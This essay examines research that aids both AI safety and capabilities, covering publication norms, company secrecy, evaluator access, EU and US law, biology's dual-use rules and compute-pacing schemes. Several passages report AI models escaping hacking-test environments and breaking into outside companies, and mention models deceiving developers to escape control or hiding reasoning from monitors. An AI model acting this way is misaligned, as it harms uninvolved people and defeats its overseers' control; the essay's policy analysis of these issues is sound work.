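In 2019 OpenAI tried a compromise with its language model GPT-2, which it worried people would use for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February and the largest nine months later. Meanwhile, four outside research institutions with access to the larger models studied the risks. OpenAI monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were building anything.

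The delay may have been unnecessary. Two students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding it was futile. But the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence either way, because Solaiman and colleagues could not observe what well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers were doing.

GPT-2 was easier to release in stages than most safety findings would be, because OpenAI could publish a small model and hold back a large one. A finding about how models work is often a single idea, and researchers cannot release a weaker version of it first.

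### The debate over interpretability

The argument about interpretability began in earnest in 2023, after the designers of the H3 language model drew on research into induction heads. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, safety researchers' worries about H3 on Twitter helped prompt a longer post on the question.

That post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, concluded that there was no general answer, and that the decision should depend mainly on how much a result helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities. It recommended sharing riskier results first with a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing the rest widely.

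Some people wanted much more secrecy, with most good interpretability research kept private. They pointed out that capabilities researchers greatly outnumber alignment researchers and have far more money, so a public insight about AI mostly reaches people who will use it to build stronger models. They also expected the problem to grow as interpretability improved, because a finding that really explains how a model works can also help model designers.

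People who favoured publication replied that interpretability was a young field where many people could make small contributions, and that secrecy would keep newcomers out. They also doubted that H3 mattered much. One commenter argued that attempts to build extra structure into neural networks almost always eventually lose out, presumably to simpler designs with more compute, though others listed exceptions such as attention. A reply to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* questioned whether interpretability needed special caution. It argued that researchers of any kind should hold back a result, as nuclear physicists once did, if they have a specific reason to think it advances capabilities.

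A third group wanted to keep publishing for now and stop later. They thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, but would reach some before it made AI safe. They therefore thought researchers should form a network of people who promise not to use what they learn to build stronger models.

Sharing risky results with trusted people first probably would not have prevented the case that started the debate, because a reviewer would probably have rated the paper on induction heads as low-risk. A rule strict enough to stop that paper would also have stopped most of the research that other safety researchers were building on. This favours publishing interpretability research by default and holding back results for which someone can name a likely use in a stronger model. Stopping publication later is harder to plan for, because somebody has to recognise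 when to stop, and by then companies may be making the decision on commercial grounds.

### "They already know"

Safety researchers who write about capabilities often defend doing so by saying that capabilities researchers already know it all. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) sets out the reasoning. The argument is that discussing capabilities helps safety researchers in several ways, including with forecasting, and that it cannot speed up capabilities research because capabilities researchers have thought about the subject longer and more carefully and will find nothing new in the discussion.

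Cameron D. used to find this argument convincing but now thinks it is wrong, partly because some questions are "high-surface-area", meaning they have many connected parts, links to other fields, and several approaches that might help. For example, psychologists changed economics with prospect theory, even though economists had been studying how people make choices for much longer. If questions about AI capabilities are like this, even the best-informed researchers will not have tried every approach, and an outsider could suggest one they missed.

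The defence is also based on the risk from each post separately. Suppose a typical post has a 1% chance of containing an idea that is new and useful to capabilities researchers. Its author can reasonably call that risk small, but if the posts are independent, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of containing at least one such idea (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is another reason to choose a rule for the whole field, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend.

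An AI agent can read a hundred forum posts to find one good idea, which a busy engineer will not do. Anthropic's agents, for example, borrowed heavily from published work on sycophancy. But those agents were doing safety research and would have had less to draw on if the sycophancy work had been secret, so the example also supports openness.

The defence is most convincing for general remarks that any specialist could make. It is much weaker for experimental results, which nobody knows until someone runs the experiment. Cameron D. offers no remedy and allows that doing nothing may be the right response. As a modest remedy, authors could ask a colleague who works on capabilities whether an idea is familiar, though asking also reveals it.

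### What companies keep to themselves

Anthropic openly says that it generally withholds its capabilities research, but it is harder to find out how much safety research companies withhold. A 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, gathers press reports and accounts from current and former staff of three leading companies.

An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, but weighed a paper's value against the effort of writing it.

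Google DeepMind seems to have become more restrictive about publishing. According to the post, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former employees told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

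Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was mostly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, which employs many more people than research on existential risk.

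Some reasons for not publishing are harmless. Writing a good paper takes time, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. Others concern safety, since a paper on how to bypass a released model's safeguards would help criminals. But *On closed-door AI safety research* also describes possible motives for "safety hoarding", in which a company withholds important safety research for commercial gain. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to have an advantage if regulation tightens. It may even hide a method that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it.

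The post presents these motives as speculation. Its best evidence comes from another industry. In a 2025 study, employees of self-driving car companies said their employers treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were therefore reluctant to share crash data.

Commercial motives are especially plausible for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Some people think such work makes up a large share of safety research at AI companies and stays unpublished because it is so useful for capabilities. A negative alignment tax thus gives a company more reason to use a method but also more reason to keep it private. Anthropic did publish Constitutional AI, and OpenAI published its work on process supervision, even though both methods had obvious commercial value. But both papers appeared by mid-2023, when less money was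 at stake.

If companies keep secret the safety methods that also improve capabilities, each has to discover them separately, and some will release models that a competitor knew how to make safer. Outside researchers also have to guess what companies have already done. They may repeat that work, or not study an obvious problem because they assume a company is working on it.

### Sharing with a few outsiders

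Companies can also share findings with selected outsiders. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the public description of the agreement does not appear to include sharing methods for dealing with those advances.

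Outside evaluators now get much more access. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

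These terms let outsiders check safety claims without giving competitors the details. But the company still decides what counts as confidential, and it has an interest in hiding embarrassing findings as well as useful ones. Readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, have to trust that the redacted evidence would have helped competitors. A neutral third party could review disputed redactions, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a capability gain. Most people with that expertise work for AI developers or want to.

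Evaluators also depend on what employees are allowed to tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the limits on this can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

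The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a message can help an evaluator and still break a confidentiality rule. Whatever happened in this case, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, including about problems an evaluator would not think to ask about. Agreements with evaluators would work better if they stated what staff can disclose without permission, as well as what the company can redact.

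### Sharing between rival states

Governments face a similar choice when a rival country could use the same research. Researchers already cooperate across such borders. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working together:

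1. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
2. It could help the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
3. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks.
4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a company used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting accidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computing clusters. Evaluations test what models can do.

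| Area | Advances capabilities | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides check only agreed facts | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | A hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable | Little direct risk, but states may push standards that favour them |
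| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on the project | High, through misuse of compute or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers train towards a test | Possible, through methods for drawing out a model's best performance | High for cyberattack tests, low for bias tests | Low for shared benchmarks, higher for joint tests of real models |

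Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification usually confirms something a country has already claimed, so it can be done without either side learning how to build a better model. For example, confirming that a model was trained on a particular dataset would reveal nothing new, whereas finding out what data it was trained on would. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers need to get the best performance out of a model. Asking a model to "think step by step" improved its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

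Countries are also more likely to trust a verification tool they helped to build. Developing it in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make backdoors harder to hide. But Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation in each area and did not try to measure the benefits. Protocols appear low-risk largely because they contain little new research, so sharing them also does little to spread new safety methods. The comparison also leaves out training methods such as RLHF, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as safety research that improves performance.

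The best-known precedent for sharing a safety technology with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised launch by either side would have endangered both. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

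A lock of this kind does not make a bomb more powerful, and engineers can describe it without describing the warhead. Some verification tools are similar. For example, a device that records how much compute a training run used does not improve the model. RLHF is different because the same training produces both its safety and capability gains. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips.

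A lock on a weapon can increase the danger even if it adds nothing to the weapon's power. According to RAND, American officials decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Making an AI system more reliable could likewise lead an army to use it in situations where it is still not reliable enough. Krueger's "ditch of danger" describes the same problem for a company.

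RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods themselves. It replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. It therefore suggests that cooperation on non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, may be safer. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

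RAND also found that earlier contact between experts had helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, while a lack of contact had made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. Talks about incident reporting could build some trust at little risk. They would not be enough for an agreement to limit AI development, though, because each side would want to check that the other was complying, which would require them to work together on verification.

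## How does existing law treat research that serves both ends?

Legislators have mostly avoided defining safety research or capabilities research. Current AI laws impose duties based on a model's release, the compute used to train it, or the size of the company that built it, regardless of the research's purpose. But legislators still have to define research if a law exempts it, and to distinguish use from experiment if a law covers a company's internal use of a model.

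### The EU's two research exclusions

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, since August 2, 2025. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules a year later.

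Article 2 of the Act, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, contains two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, but does not exempt "testing in real world conditions".

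Both exclusions are narrower than they look. A laboratory that uses an ordinary commercial model for its research cannot rely on paragraph 6, because the model was not developed solely for scientific research. Paragraph 8 stops applying once a system is put into service, which the Act defines to include a company's "own use". A developer that uses a new AI system to work on its own code may therefore lose the exclusion without releasing the system.

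Whether the AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them is disputed, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that this exclusion is narrow. A model becomes useful inside a company once staff connect it to tools and give it permissions, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) treats a model in such a system as already on the market. But the same recital makes an exception for models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and Pistillo considers the question open.

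The Act also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research and defines neither. Pistillo looks for help in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats experiments more lightly if they take place under controlled conditions and involve less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, AI research would count as scientific if it is small, contained and not aimed at improving products or capabilities. Pistillo tentatively sorts some examples this way:

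| Research | Pistillo's classification | Usual label in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Models given a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that researchers can study it | Scientific | Safety |
| Models trained for interpretability research | Scientific | Safety |
| Reinforcement learning that fixes vulnerabilities in current AI systems | Product-oriented | Safety |
| Making better use of the chips that train and run models | Product-oriented | Capabilities |

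The third row shows that the EU's distinction differs from the one between safety and capabilities. RLHF would probably count as product-oriented too, whatever its inventors intended. Pistillo also sees problems with both tests. A test of scale would exclude CERN's particle collider, which is plainly science, and purpose is unclear when general findings may later help to train a stronger model. The work on induction heads, for example, would have passed as scientific.

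The exclusions fit some academic research poorly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers often publish models and code with their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and that doing so may make them liable under the Act. A university that shares its work could then have more obligations than a company that experiments in private.

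### When safety tests reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during its tests and attacked three outside organisations. Google later reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a similar test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

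Companies run tests like these partly to find out how dangerous a model is, so most people in the field would call them safety research. These tests also harmed or endangered people who had not agreed to take part. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a series of crimes.

The AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On October 9 the Commission also convened its scientific panel to discuss loss of control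 over models, according to its *AI scientific panel* page.

As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission had opened no formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

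Some lawyers argue that paragraph 8 exempts the incidents from the law because they happened during testing. The argument is strong for a model that nobody has released or used for ordinary work, because the paragraph does not limit the exemption to tests that go well.

The Commission could reply that the exception for real-world testing applies, but the Act's definition fits this case awkwardly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. OpenAI's models did reach the real world, but the company had not planned a trial there. A court could hold that a test stops being a laboratory test once the model can reach the internet, or that the exception covers only trials that someone meant to run outside the laboratory.

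A better reply may depend on how else the companies were using the models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. If staff were also using that model in their daily work, the Commission could argue that it was already in service. The companies' case would be stronger if staff had used it only for experiments.

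The Commission could also focus on the company's precautions. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits developers to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

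Reporting duties are also uncertain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did notify European regulators. If the next company is not required to, regulators might not learn that an unreleased model has shown it can cause harm.

The simplest remedy would be to keep the exemption for experiments but end it when a test affects outsiders. An inspector could apply that rule without deciding whether the test was for safety or capabilities.

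### What triggers the American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 120 times the compute needed to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. No university is known to train models with that much compute, so the law leaves out almost all academic safety research without defining it.

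The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whatever their purpose. Suppose a company uses 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁵ to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The total is 10.1 × 10²⁵, so the safety training takes the model over the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 have nearly identical provisions on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Both laws require developers to publish a report on a model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party. For models they keep to themselves, large developers must still explain how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments every quarter.

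Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Huxiu's commentary says the law lists development among its triggers, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
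| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main trigger for public disclosure | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| How it reaches work inside the company | Risk assessments of internal use and quarterly summaries | Risk assessments of internal use, quarterly summaries and registration of developers | Development named as a trigger; outside audits from 2028 |

Laws in California and New York partly cover internal research. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results.

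If a company gives an unreleased model to ten interpretability researchers who run a million automated experiments on it, the work is a small research project by number of staff but extensive use by volume. The same uncertainty would apply if the ten people were trying to make the model better at coding, so the laws at least give companies no reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research.

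SB 53 treats safety tests differently in one place. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The exception makes sense, since researchers would otherwise have to file a report whenever a deception test succeeded. But people could disagree about what a test was designed to provoke. For example, a model might deceive its testers during an exercise designed to test hacking, and the state would probably want a report of that.

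### Regulating the developer

Kwon and Casper doubt that rules built around a product's release can keep up with models used inside a company. A developer may retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools, or split it into several versions, and there is no release date at which to check it. The state laws and the EU's code let the company decide which changes are large enough to report. A long series of small changes could make a model far more capable without any of them meeting the company's threshold for reporting.

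The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would require developers to hand over code and models on request. But its ban on deploying models without complying applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, and regulators would have to know that a system existed before they could ask about it.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organisations instead of regulating each model. It argues that risk also comes from how a developer trains models, how it uses them internally, and how well it protects its secrets. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's overall management as well as its individual loans.

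This approach suits research with two purposes. A supervisor could require every project in the company to use secure test environments, limit what agents may do and report accidents promptly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests would be subject to those requirements from the start, and neither company could avoid them by calling a project research.

Deciding which companies to cover is harder. A revenue threshold misses a company that raises billions from investors but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that its first product would be superintelligence, so it could do years of advanced research before earning $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using spending on AI research and development as a trigger. That would cover such a company and count safety and capabilities spending together. But it could miss a small team that finds a much cheaper method, and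 it doesn't address people who modify a model they've downloaded.

A supervisor would also need more than the company's own account. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments, but Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to check those summaries against the underlying data. The Illinois audits could help, depending on how much the auditors are allowed to see.

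### Protecting outside testers

Independent researchers face a different legal problem, because their tests can look to a company much like a criminal's activity. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a tester may have to ask for that help repeatedly and try to defeat the safeguards. The company's terms of service often forbid this, and the tester may lose their account or face a claim under laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks.

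*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for the same work. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers beforehand, so that companies could not select only researchers they favour.

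American law only partly protects researchers who test AI systems. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research by whether the work was meant to find or fix a security flaw, whether the tester tried to avoid harm, and whether the results mainly serve security. That definition fits a test of whether passwords can be stolen better than a test for racial bias or dangerous advice. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

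In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a proposed exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, not from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. Voluntary commitments by companies would address those obstacles directly, but a statute would be more dependable because a company could withdraw its commitments after an embarrassing result.

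Any such protection needs a definition of good faith, and the best definitions rely on conduct because a protective motive is much harder to prove. A tester can show that they used their own account, stopped once they had proved the flaw, and told the company before the public. This standard would solve the legal problem of testing, but published findings could still help someone build a stronger or more dangerous model.

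A developer's safe harbour also covers only that developer's systems. OpenAI's would not have protected anyone whose agent broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI cannot give permission on another company's behalf.

### How biology defined dangerous research

Biologists faced the problem of research that could both help and harm long before AI researchers did. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Their work could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but it could also help someone make a pandemic virus.

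The US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern" in 2012 and added detailed rules for research institutions in 2014. It had three stages:

1. A researcher checked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and highly pathogenic bird flu.
2. A review committee at the institution checked whether the project could be expected to produce any of seven listed effects. These included making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment, defeating a vaccine, and recreating an extinct agent.
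3. If so, the committee judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious and widespread harm. If they could, the institution had 90 days to send the agency funding the work a plan for reducing the risk.

The researcher's motive did not determine whether a project met the two criteria. A vaccine project and a weapons project that made the same virus more contagious would both meet them. The first two stages were also fairly objective, so only a small number of projects required difficult judgement.

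The short list left out some worrying work. In 2017 Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by mail. An American company paid for the work because it wanted a better smallpox vaccine. Smallpox was one of the 15 agents on the list but horsepox was not, even though the same methods could help someone recreate smallpox. The US policy also applied only to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research, though at those institutions it covered privately funded projects too.

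In May 2024 the government published a broader policy that covered many more agents and nine outcomes, and required stricter review for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Its definition covers work on any infectious agent or toxin, not just those on a list, if the work could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, which are much like those in the older policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

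The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, leaving institutions with the 2024 policy, which the government had already decided to change, and a pause whose scope depended on a broad new definition. Dropping the list closes the horsepox gap but also makes reviewers consider a much larger amount of ordinary disease research.

### What AI could borrow

The most useful part of the biology policy is its attention to foreseeable results. A reviewer of AI research could ask whether a project is likely to produce a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards, a way for models to hide their reasoning from monitors, or a large improvement in automated AI research. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire already works somewhat like this. Reviewers could also require precautions without banning a project, such as having researchers report a flaw to developers before publishing it.

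AI research has no good equivalent to the list of agents. If 20 of a university's 1,000 biology projects involve a listed pathogen, the committee can ignore the other 980. But if an AI company runs 1,000 projects on the same general-purpose model, the committee would have to review all of them or none, depending on whether that model is listed.

Speed is another difficulty. A 90-day deadline is reasonable for a laboratory that spends years on one virus, but Anthropic's automated safety researchers can try several new methods in a day. A committee could approve the overall project and set limits on it, but it could not review every new method.

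The funding condition transfers to AI even less well. Universities accept federal rules because they need federal grants, but most frontier AI research takes place in companies that don't need them, so threatening to withhold grants would have no effect. The gap is smaller in biology, where the 2025 order called for a strategy on research done without federal money, including any new laws needed.

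One set of US biology regulations does apply to private laboratories. Anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, whoever funds the work, and needs approval for some experiments. This control requires a physical thing to register. In frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is a large stock of advanced chips, but the same chips can be used to run safety experiments and to train stronger models.

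## Could a regulator separate capabilities computing from safety computing?

Existing laws mostly avoid defining capabilities research, but some proposals to slow AI development cannot work without a definition. Such proposals gained attention on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

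The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means setting the speed at which companies develop more capable frontier models. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Sam Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

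The signers left open what "automated AI development" includes. An agent that looks for ways to stop a model from lying is automating AI research, and so is one that looks for ways to make training cheaper. Four months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought the main problem with pacing was that "no one knows what that means". He warned that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will later adopt a flawed version. He also described the consensus for pacing in Washington and San Francisco as fragile, growing and shrinking from week to week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit on self-improving AI systems.

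### Why measure compute?

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. A company therefore needs a way to show its rivals that it has slowed down.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every proposal for pacing AI development, short of switching off the chips, requires checks on how companies use their compute. Otherwise, a company could follow the rules on the chips that inspectors watch and break them on others. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using any chips they can't see.

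A regulator could restrict only the large training runs that produce new frontier models, which are fairly easy to recognise. Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better methods during the restriction, creating a "software overhang". If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months, for example, that level would need only one-eighth as much compute by the end of a two-year ban. Capabilities could then jump suddenly, and someone might steal the unused methods before the ban ended. Lifland therefore also wants to slow the experiments that produce these methods. But telling a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment is much harder than recognising a large training run.

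### Dean and Larsen's scheme

The most detailed plan for doing this comes from two of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report what share of their compute goes to capabilities work and then reduce it. The reporting has four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). For a research job, the record includes the owner, the code, the datasets, and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's use of a model, it includes whether the company later trains on the results.
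2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and staff then label each job as capabilities or non-capabilities work, and the company estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects. A project that uses more compute is more likely to be in the sample.
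4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. They want to move the reports into financial disclosures or another channel with real liability as soon as possible, so that executives have a strong reason to check the figures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already included a measure of how the company allocates its compute.

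The plan gives the following example of a company's compute before and after pacing:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total capabilities share** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
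| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Pacing frees 46% of the company's compute. Of that, 32 percentage points go to customers and only 7 go to non-capabilities research, although this nearly triples that research's share. The company would lose less money than in a complete pause because it could sell much more access to its existing models.

In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

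### When a company relabels its work

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to get around it. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities work could be using 26%.

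Misclassified work is one of the problems that worry them most, because it can happen without anyone lying. A company with a 20% cap could publish the paced figures in the table when only 1 point of its 11% for non-capabilities R&D is work that does little for capabilities. The other 10 points could be mixed projects, such as training a model to reason in steps that people can check. The company's true capabilities share would then be 30%, or 1.5 times the cap, but its published totals would be identical to those of a company that classified its work correctly.

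The random sample would help expose this. About 27 of the 30 sampled projects would be mixed. Even if the company had mislabelled only 1 of the 11 points, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 94% of the time. But the auditor would have to know the field well enough to recognise it, because the researchers may sincerely describe the project as safety research, as OpenAI's researchers did with process supervision.

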